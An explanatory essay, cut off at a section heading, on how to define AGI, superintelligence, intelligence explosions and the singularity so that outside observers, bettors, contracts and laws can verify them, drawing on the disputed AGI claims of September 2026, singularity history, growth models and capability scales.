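# Defining transformative AI events so that outside observers can verify them

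## What an outside observer needs from a definition

People now forecast, bet on, write contracts about and draft laws on events that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The best known is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental work. Someone has to decide whether the event has happened, often an outside observer who does not work for the company that built the AI and sees only what the company publishes, sells, leaks or opens to inspection. In September 2026 two well-placed people said that AGI had arrived, and outside observers had no way to check.

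On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said "I think we're there", but left it to readers to decide (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his post as the plainest such statement yet from the chief executive of a company that large.

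Many people disagreed, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply to Huang that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the announcement came years late. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls a 2023 essay in which Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models already qualified as AGI.

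Observers with much the same public evidence have concluded that AGI arrived in 2023, that it arrived in September 2026, and that it has yet to arrive. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) identifies the problem, which is that neither Brockman's statement nor Huang's specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Journalists did supply definitions for Brockman's claim from OpenAI's past statements, but the definitions differed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the company's charter, which speaks of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalled a version that covers all such work. AI could reach the first standard many years before the second. Constantin gave "generally smarter than humans", and The Next Web identified that phrase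 as the one Brockman had used. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans OpenAI meant, and what the systems would be smarter at.

Outside observers need a definition that gives them a test to apply. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for sidestepping the question of what intelligence is. Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if a human in conversation with it cannot tell it from a person. Yet Brockman went on to call AGI "this blurry thing", and could not say whether the model that crosses most people's threshold was the previous one, Astra or the next. Asked at the launch briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a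 report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. That description gives observers no way to check when AGI has arrived.

Huang's claim in March was easier to check because it answered a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI was already here, according to Fortune (2026). An outside observer can look for such a company, but the test doesn't specify who values the business, how long it must hold that value or how much humans may help. Huang's September declaration, which TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts as his second in a year, offered no such test, so readers were left to weigh his interests. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, The Next Web notes, and Huang's post promised 400,000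 more Nvidia chips. Those interests are a reason to want a test, but they do not show that Huang was wrong. Investors seem to have been indifferent, since *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why the market did not care.

### Five names for different events

Definitions of AGI differ on what work a machine must do, how well it must do it and how it is tested, and they have narrowed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". In *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (Scientific American, 2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions shrank to mental tasks as robots kept struggling with physical objects, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.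 A machine that cannot grease a car therefore fails Minsky's version but may pass the later one.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, even though the range of a system's abilities is separate from their level. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

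Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on AI's effects, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they changed enough of the economy, and a highly capable system that nobody deployed would not.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, so that each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger. It could run for some time inside one company before anyone outside felt its effects. The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier expectations fail. It is the loosest of the five terms because it depends on what observers expected as much as on the machines themselves.

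Because these events can come apart, a forecaster who gives a date for one of them has not given a date for the others.

### From a concept to a rule that settles the matter

Much of the argument in September mixed up the concept, the operational definition and the resolution criteria. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, shows how they differ.

The concept is the idea being defined, here something like the practical competence of an ordinary adult. An operational definition names the observation or procedure used to decide whether the concept applies. Wozniak's operational definition is that the machine can walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle a particular forecast question, market or bet. Nobody seems to have agreed on any for the coffee test. Such criteria would have to state how many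 homes the machine visits, in how many it must succeed, whether a person may control it remotely, who observes, and by what date it must succeed. They would also have to cover the possibility that nobody ever runs the test.

Agreement on a test is more useful than agreement on a concept, because people who share a concept can still dispute a bet's payout. According to AGI Society, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that an AI which completes at least eight would give strong evidence of generality. Someone who thinks the tasks have little to do with intelligence can still count how many an AI has completed. Two people with incompatible ideas of AGI could therefore bet on the result, provided they first wrote down what counts as completing each task.

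### False alarms, misses and stand-ins

A definition of an AI event can fail in two ways. It can give a false alarm, counting the event as having happened when it has not, or a miss, failing to count the event when it has happened. Suppose the event of interest is the mass replacement of office workers. The rule "AI can hold an open-ended conversation" gave a false alarm in 2023. A rule based on Walsh's remark, under which AGI has not arrived until no child can beat the machine at anything, risks a miss, because an AI could replace office workers on a mass scale and still fail at some trivial game.

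Making an alarm less sensitive cuts the false alarms and adds misses. Where to set it depends on what each error costs. Say an observer thinks the event has happened with probability *p*, that acting on a false alarm would cost *F*, and that a miss would cost *M*. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

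If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the observer should act once the event is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the observer should act once the probability of the event reaches 10%. Two people who read the evidence identically may therefore want different definitions because the errors would harm them differently.

Definitions also go wrong because people can't directly measure most of what they care about, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Exams are a familiar proxy for mental ability, but Mitchell warns that they work poorly for machines. A person who does well on the bar exam can usually do related tasks that the exam didn't test, but an AI may have reached the same score by drawing on its training data, so the score doesn't reliably show that it can do those tasks.

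Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once people are rewarded for moving it. If a restaurant gives a free dessert for every five-star review, its rating rises even though the food hasn't improved. When an AI benchmark decides who may claim AGI and the claim is worth money, developers have the same incentive, on a larger scale, to raise their scores without making their systems more capable.

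### Six questions to put to a definition

1. Can an outsider observe it? AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, the company's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Outsiders could read the argument. They could not try the model.

2. Does it yield a date? Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2024 that it no longer seemed like a moment in time. Gradual change is no bar to a date, though. People grow up gradually, and the law still makes them adults on a particular birthday.

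3. Can it be applied in time to act? Brockman suggested at the briefing that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about this time. A historian can work with that. A regulator who has to decide this month cannot.

4. Would two independent judges agree? They need the same rule and the same procedure, down to details that look minor: Astra's score on ARC Prize's benchmark was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model.

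5. Is it hard to fake or suppress? Faking gets most of the attention, because companies like to announce triumphs. But a developer that would face new duties or lose revenue once the event occurred has a reason to hold a system back, or to test it less thoroughly than it could.

6. Does it track what people care about? A rule can do well on every other count and fail here. "An AI company releases a model with a 7 in its name" is public, datable and quick to check, and two judges would never quarrel over it. It is also worthless.

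The sixth question conflicts with the others. OpenAI's charter definition does fairly well on it, since most people care whether machines can outperform them at most paid work, but it does badly on agreement between judges. Johnson objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The charter also provides no list of jobs and no way to compare performance. Adding a list would make the definition easier to check but would tie it to one person's choice of jobs.

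### Why the use decides which errors matter

A forecaster who gets an event wrong loses accuracy and perhaps some reputation. These losses do little harm, and a forecaster who worries about them can ask about several thresholds side by side. Ambiguity does more harm, because if a hundred people each use their own idea of AGI, their average answer is not a forecast of any particular event.

In a bet or a prediction market, an error moves money from one side to the other, so before anyone bets, false alarms and misses are equally bad overall. Bettors can accept a crude proxy if both sides read the rule first. They need a date and a rule that leaves the judge little to interpret.

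When a contract relies on the definition, at least one party stands to gain from how it is applied, and that party often has better information. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once used AGI as a trigger, a condition that changes rights, duties or payments when it is met. Whoever profits from a trigger will want to declare it met early, and whoever pays will want to deny it, so it is very important that the definition resist both faking and suppression. The parties can at least negotiate which kind of error they would rather accept and set a price for it.

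Laws bind people who never agreed to their wording. A false alarm can halt harmless work, while a miss can leave a dangerous system without oversight, possibly permanently. By the arithmetic above, a legislator who fears irreversible harm has reason to accept a fair number of false alarms. Such a legislator also has reason to insist on a rule that officials can apply early, which the term "AGI" will not provide. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all of the term's definitions is "simply impossible", and that the choice of definition could change which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

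## Deciding what the event is: why a horizon of prediction cannot be checked

A legislator who gives up on the term "AGI" may consider "the singularity" instead, because it sounds like something that happens on a particular day. The word has several meanings, and an outside observer with enough access could check some of them. The most popular meaning is a horizon, a point beyond which people cannot predict or understand what follows. An observer could not check that one even with access, because the definition doesn't specify anything to look for.

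### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest source is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam spent one sentence on the idea, gave no date, and mentioned neither thinking machines nor anybody's ability to foresee the future. This is not yet a horizon of prediction, because people can foresee the end of a way of life long in advance.

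In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the 20th century, and by 2001 everyone could see that no one had. Checking *all* intellectual activities would take a great deal of work, but Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, so an observer at least knows what to test.

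The idea of a prediction horizon came from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. In a 1983 column for the magazine Omni, part of which appears in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As evidence, he wrote that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium, describes writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

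The 1993 paper defines the event in two ways. The first is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The second is the point where "our old models must be discarded". He treated this as a consequence of the first and gave no separate test for it. In a 2001 interview, which SF Dictionary also excerpts, he connected the two by saying that once the creative impetus comes from something smarter than people, the results are in some sense unknowable.

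Over the years, Vinge came to describe the singularity mainly as a point beyond which prediction fails. He told Wired in 1995 that he had chosen the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to a record kept by Elon University. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

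Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the idea famous, expects the singularity in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at the date. He extrapolated the price of computing, projecting that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, and combined this with a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the theory behind the extrapolation. Each technology grows exponentially and then levels off, but a steeper successor takes over, so the total keeps growing exponentially. They also mention a count of nine overlapping theories of what the singularity is.

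In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) reduced the careful versions to three shared features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. An observer can measure acceleration once someone has picked a quantity, though Eden's candidates range from computing power per dollar to the density of energy flows. Superintelligence is harder to measure, because Eden expects IQ scores, the obvious test, to become meaningless for such minds and supplies no other test. Discontinuity is Vinge's wall again. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light escapes, and says the discontinuity could last anywhere from a few hours to several decades.

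The three features need not go together. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier ones in the history of the cosmos. So observers who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred.

### Trying to use the horizon

Suppose a contract makes payment due when the world passes the point beyond which people cannot predict or understand what follows. The contract would have to specify which people, because that point depends on who is doing the predicting. Vinge's favourite comparison was with animals. In a 2008 interview that Orban reprints in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he was having, and by that standard goldfish have been beyond their horizon throughout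 human history.

People also differ in how far ahead they can predict, and the same person can predict further ahead on some subjects than on others. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that the calamity von Neumann expected soon after the war never came. When Vinge started writing in the mid-1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead seemed to be about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination as he got old.

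A horizon of prediction is even harder to check if people can enhance their own minds. Vinge (2010) reported that some enthusiasts hope anyone who grows smarter along with the machines will find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technical revolutions. Such a person would meet no horizon, while an unenhanced person would face one at the same time.

The contract also needs a date, and a horizon of prediction moves. *The event horizon is near*, a short undated post, makes this point with a black hole, whose horizon "always appears to be further down" to someone falling in. For example, suppose that in 2020 people could see 20 years ahead, to 2040. If change speeds up and by 2030 they can see only 12 years ahead, the horizon is at 2042, two years later than before, even though their foresight has shrunk by eight years.

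If people in year *t* can predict *H*(*t*) years ahead, the horizon is at year *t* + *H*(*t*). It moves later whenever *H* shrinks by less than a year per year. People would reach it only if *H* fell to zero, at which point they could not predict the next morning. Vinge may have meant something that drastic, since he wondered what would happen a day or two after the singularity. Most people who talk about the horizon mean something milder, in which *H* stays above zero and people never reach the horizon.

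Historians could not verify the event for themselves by looking back. They could collect forecasts about later years and look for the year from which the forecasts stopped working, but somebody would have to understand events well enough to score the forecasts. If people can do this, what followed was not beyond their understanding. If they can't, they cannot certify that the event took place. A superhuman AI could score the forecasts for them, but they would have to trust its scores. Any date found this way would also come too late for a regulator.

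Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't show whether a horizon of prediction exists. Suppose a forecaster describes the world of 2035. If the description proves badly wrong, a believer in the horizon can count that as support. If it proves right, the believer can say that the horizon lies later, or that the forecast covered only superficial changes. If little has changed by 2035, the believer can say that the horizon is still to come.

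In a 2007 talk, Vinge listed symptoms we would see if the Singularity failed to happen: software projects that fail more and more spectacularly as hardware improves, then weaker demand for advanced hardware, and by 2040, nerds in old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. Each of these would count against the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but he offered no symptom that would count against the horizon of prediction.

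The historian Michael Bess objects more broadly in *Appendix L* that visions like Kurzweil's are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because only someone standing outside history could confirm them. That seems right about Kurzweil's larger story, in which mind eventually spreads through the universe, but it is too harsh on his 2045 date, which anyone alive in 2046 can check if Kurzweil says what to look for.

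Putting a number on the claim does not make it checkable. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, present a formal metric for how near the singularity is. They list nine abilities, among them creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems, and seven milestones, such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. They choose the probabilities themselves, update them with Bayes' theorem, and average the nine results to get 83%. Any ability without evidence stays at 50%, so the method would have given 50% even if AI had achieved nothing. They also set no date by which they could be proved wrong.

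### Looking for the infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or stops being well defined. If technology grew along a curve with such a point, the event would have an exact date. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces Vinge's term to this usage. Vinge's 1983 column suggests that he took it from black holes, and Eden concludes the same. The mathematical reading is still worth testing because a horizon of prediction doesn't provide an exact date.

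Most singularity forecasts rest on exponential growth, which has no special point. Something that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and the hundredth doubling takes as long as the first. The place where the curve seems to turn upward on a chart depends on the scale of the axis. Toby Walsh, who later doubted the AGI claims of September 2026, raised this as a quibble in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He contrasted 2^*t*, which stays finite at every date, with 1/(1 − *t*), which has a singularity at *t* = 1. He added that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* makes the same objection to Kurzweil.

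After Kevin Kelly called the mathematical singularity "illusionary" on his blog, The Technium, Kurzweil agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, and said that infinity was not relevant. He kept the event horizon but weakened it, writing that seeing past the singularity is difficult but that people can still use their intelligence to make meaningful statements about what lies beyond. This is probably true, and it means that the horizon is a matter of degree, with no definite boundary for a contract to refer to.

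Some growth does reach infinity on a definite date. Write *x* for the size of whatever is growing, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*e*).

Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* · *x*^*e*. If *e* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *e* is greater than zero, the rate rises as *x* grows, and a curve starting from *x* = 1 reaches infinity at time 1/(*e* · *k*).

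Take *e* = 1 and *k* = 0.02, with time in years. The equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = 0.02*x*², and its solution is

*x* = 1/(1 − 0.02*t*).

Growth begins at 2% a year, as in the exponential case, but reaches 4% at year 25 and 100% at year 49. At year 50 the denominator is zero. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years.

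Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, offers a reason AI might follow such a curve. While human engineers improve AI, their ability stays fixed and AI grows exponentially. Once AI matches the engineers, it takes over their job, and its growth rate becomes proportional to the square of its own level, which is the case *e* = 1. Kendiukhov uses processor speed, doubling every 18 months, as a proxy for AI's level and assumes that humans start 100 times ahead. On these assumptions, AI catches up in about ten years, and its level becomes infinite just over two years later.

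Kendiukhov offers these figures as an illustration and points out that a tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by only about five years. But the estimates he cites for the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a spread that moves the date by nearly 60 years.

Physical processes may also be too slow to sustain growth of this kind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed to complete the feedback loop must rapidly approach zero. In the worked example, the tenth doubling takes about 18 days and the twentieth about 25 minutes. If any step in the loop takes a fixed time, such as building a factory or running an experiment, the doubling time cannot keep shrinking toward zero. Self-improvement alone does not guarantee large gains either. Walsh notes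 that if each generation of AI gains only half as much as the one before, an endless series of improvements never more than doubles the system's intelligence.

An observer can thus fit a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time, but cannot observe it getting there. The usual method is to plot 1/*x*, which in the worked case gives a straight line that falls by 0.02 a year, and extend the line to zero. Any evidence comes from the part of the line before the extension.

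Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, extended the pattern to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve in Science that fitted past world population well and reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On that day a little over eight billion people were alive. Growth had left the curve long before then. Kendiukhov dates the change to about 1970, and Singularity Hypothesis' *singularity as phase transition* (2011), a blog post about such fits, already described a change of regime well before 2026 as inevitable because fertility was falling. Adams and von Foerster gave dates, so anyone can see that their predictions failed.

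Until the line breaks, other curves can fit the data almost as well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* highlights growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every 25 years. The table compares the resulting sizes, with annual growth in brackets.

| Year | Constant growth | Growth rate doubles every 25 years | Finite-time curve |
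|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 2.1 (4%) | 2 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 4.3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 8.0 (8%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 8.7 (8%) | infinite |

For the first 25 years, the growth rates in the last two columns differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, a gap that a single recession would hide. But one curve eventually goes to infinity, while the other reaches 8% a year. An observer who announced at year 25 that a singularity would come in year 50 would be guessing which curve the world was on.

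Kendiukhov sees infinity as a useful criterion because it is unambiguous. An AI that reached infinity would have passed every threshold anyone might propose, so nobody could mistake a lesser event for a singularity. He also grants that AI cannot reach infinity in practice. A trigger set at infinity would therefore never give a false alarm, but it would miss every real event. A finite growth rate, as in the economic tests for a singularity, would work better, but choosing one means setting a threshold and giving up the mathematical definition.

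### Measuring how far ahead people can see

A horizon of prediction can be made partly checkable by measuring it. Weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they go, until they are no better than the average weather for the time of year. Measuring how far ahead forecasts still beat a simple baseline like this would also work for technology.

Ask a fixed group of forecasters many yes-or-no questions and have them put a probability *f* on each. When a question resolves, record the outcome *o* as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the average squared error over all *N* questions:

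*BS* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To see whether the forecasters know anything, compare them with a naive baseline, such as someone who gives every question the rate at which similar questions resolved yes in the past. The Brier skill score is

*BSS* = 1 − *BS*/*BS*(baseline).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts only as good as the baseline have a skill of 0. The measured horizon is the shortest lead time at which skill falls to 0.

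Suppose 30% of the questions resolve yes and the baseline always answers 30%. Its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the forecasters score 0.105 on questions a year ahead, their skill is 0.5. At three years they score 0.168 and their skill is 0.2. At six years they score 0.21, the same as the baseline, so the horizon is six years.

This is much better than the wall. It specifies who is predicting and what they predict, so two judges with the same data would get the same number. It also makes the claim refutable. Someone who believes the horizon is shrinking can predict that it will fall from six years to two by 2032, and if it rises to eight instead, they were wrong. A contract could use it by paying out the first time the measured horizon drops below one year.

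The contract would be a bad one, partly because nobody can score a six-year forecast for six years. An observer could use forecasting skill at three months as an early signal, but three-month questions tend to be about small things. The measured horizon also depends heavily on who writes the questions, since questions about elections and chip prices would give a different horizon from questions about the behaviour of unreleased AI systems. Because a single surprise can upset dozens of related answers at once, even a long list of questions may contain only a few independent tests.

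A worse defect is that forecasting skill can vanish for reasons unrelated to AI. A war or a pandemic would shorten the horizon and set off a false alarm. So would complete calm. If nothing ever changed, the baseline would always be right, no forecaster could beat it, and the measured horizon would be zero even though the world was entirely predictable. A laboratory that hid its best system would also shorten the horizon by making outsiders' forecasts worse, even though its own staff could predict the next year quite well.

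If the forecasters use AI that is good at forecasting, their measured horizon may instead lengthen while society is being transformed, and the trigger would miss the event. Excluding AI would avoid this, but the contract would then measure what unaided people can foresee, and few important decisions would still depend on that. Measured skill helps show how far to trust a forecast, but it is a poor sign of whether a particular event has happened.

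### What the wall is good for

Someone could accept all of this and still defend Vinge. He was trying to explain why superhuman intelligence would matter more than other inventions, and he never proposed his horizon as a clause in a contract. On this view, people should care about the horizon because the assumptions behind their plans may stop holding beyond it. A pension fund that promises payments in 2060 makes many assumptions about work, wages and who makes the decisions. If minds that nobody can anticipate come to shape those things, the fund's models fail all at once, and its trustees would not learn that from any list of benchmark scores.

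Vinge made sensible use of the singularity, a concept that has no test. He told his 2007 audience that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, and then devoted the talk to futures in which it does not happen, since planning could help in those.

The defence works as long as nobody takes "unknowable" literally, and Vinge did not. In the 1993 paper he speculated at some length about the world after superhuman AI. He considered human extinction, and machines of human-level ability doing narrow jobs inside larger minds, and he thought the best guesses would come from thinking about minds of a different quality from ours rather than just faster ones. His claim then becomes a warning to put much less confidence in forecasts about the world after superhuman AI than in forecasts about the world before it. A planner can act on that warning, but it could not settle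 a bet on the singularity.

### Whether there is an event to define

A different objection is that there is no single event to define, so searching for a better definition is a mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about AGI in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects but define it by a system's properties, which are only loosely linked to those effects. The effects depend on how businesses, governments and individuals put a system to use, which takes years and requires many further inventions. Nobody can know on the day of its release whether a system will transform anything, so it could be identified as AGI only in hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that something had happened.

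In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about how researchers choose their goals. One trap they describe is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they have the same aim because they use the same word. They would rather researchers state specific goals and accept that several are worth pursuing.

If AGI were a milestone like the first nuclear test, we would expect investors to have reacted more strongly to the announcements of September 2026. Their muted reaction is only weak evidence that it isn't one, since they may have disbelieved the announcements or already priced in the technology.

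One reply to this objection is that even if "AGI" covers many events, each may still have a date. Examples are a system's first success at a stated set of tasks and the first year in which a country's output grows at a stated rate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could agree, since they also advise being specific.

Another reply comes from Good's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden jump in AI's effects, because slow adoption sets the pace. But the feedback loop Good described would not have to wait for adoption outside the company that ran it, and in Kendiukhov's model the law of growth changes at the moment AI matches its engineers. That moment could be the most important in the whole process and the best time to act. Dropping the word "AGI" does not answer the empirical question of whether the loop would speed up in this way or run into Walsh's diminishing returns.

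Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case when they separate a system's abilities from its effects. If a definition mixes the two, as "AI capable of transforming the economy" does, an observer cannot tell whether to test the AI or examine the economy. Testing their own forecast of gradual change also depends on this separation. Someone has to measure abilities and effects separately, and keep using the same measures long enough to see whether a jump in one produces a jump in the other.

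## Choosing what to measure: tests of ability

Observers can get an answer sooner by measuring abilities than by measuring effects, because testers can examine a new model within weeks of its release. But testing whether a machine is "as able as a human" requires first deciding which humans to compare it with, on which tasks, and how often it has to succeed. Three proposals from 2023 and 2025 make these choices differently.

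### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's scale, which rates performance and generality separately. The scale compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The level below Competent is Emerging, for systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, on which a system reaches its level. The paper rates Deep Blue as Virtuoso, but only at chess. It rates the 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, because ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level but fell short of that level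 on most other tasks.

These levels help explain part of the argument in September 2026 about whether AGI had arrived. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about the language models of 2023 at the Emerging level, and OpenAI's charter definition nearer to Virtuoso. People who disagreed may have been thinking of levels three steps apart.

The scale can't settle a bet, though, because it doesn't include a test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 80 out of 100 tasks would be Competent AGI if "most tasks" means a majority, but not if it means 90%.

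Percentiles are also hard to measure. To find the 99th percentile of skilled translators, a tester needs several hundred translators, because in a sample of 100 the estimate depends on the best one or two. The tester must also decide whether the translators can use AI tools, a question Morris and colleagues also left open. If they can, the human standard rises whenever the tools improve, and a system could get better for years without moving up a level.

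A rating is easier to refute than to establish. A few ordinary tasks that people can do and the system can't are enough to refute it, while establishing it requires success on a broad suite of tasks that testers keep expanding. Researchers can work with a changing suite, but bettors need to know the tasks before they bet.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers published a successor to the levels, which divides cognition into ten faculties and compares a system with ordinary people on each, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties whose existing tests they thought were weakest. So more than two years after the levels appeared, half of the faculties still lacked a good test.

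### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its level at each. Its list of skills is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad domains from the theory and weights each at 10%, and a system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

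| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but GPT-5's scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not rise. Storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as still following a correction that a user made last week. A human assistant who scored zero on storage would soon lose their job, even if they were very good at mathematics.

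Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two judges who choose different tests may reach different totals. The definition also sets a strange standard for people, since a deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing even though nobody would doubt the professor's general intelligence.

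A contract that needs a current score has a more basic problem, because the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. They also warn that their score does not directly predict automation, since it measures general mental abilities and leaves out specialised know-how that employers pay for. A legislator worried about jobs would therefore need a different measure even if someone updated the scores every week.

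### How long a task an AI can finish

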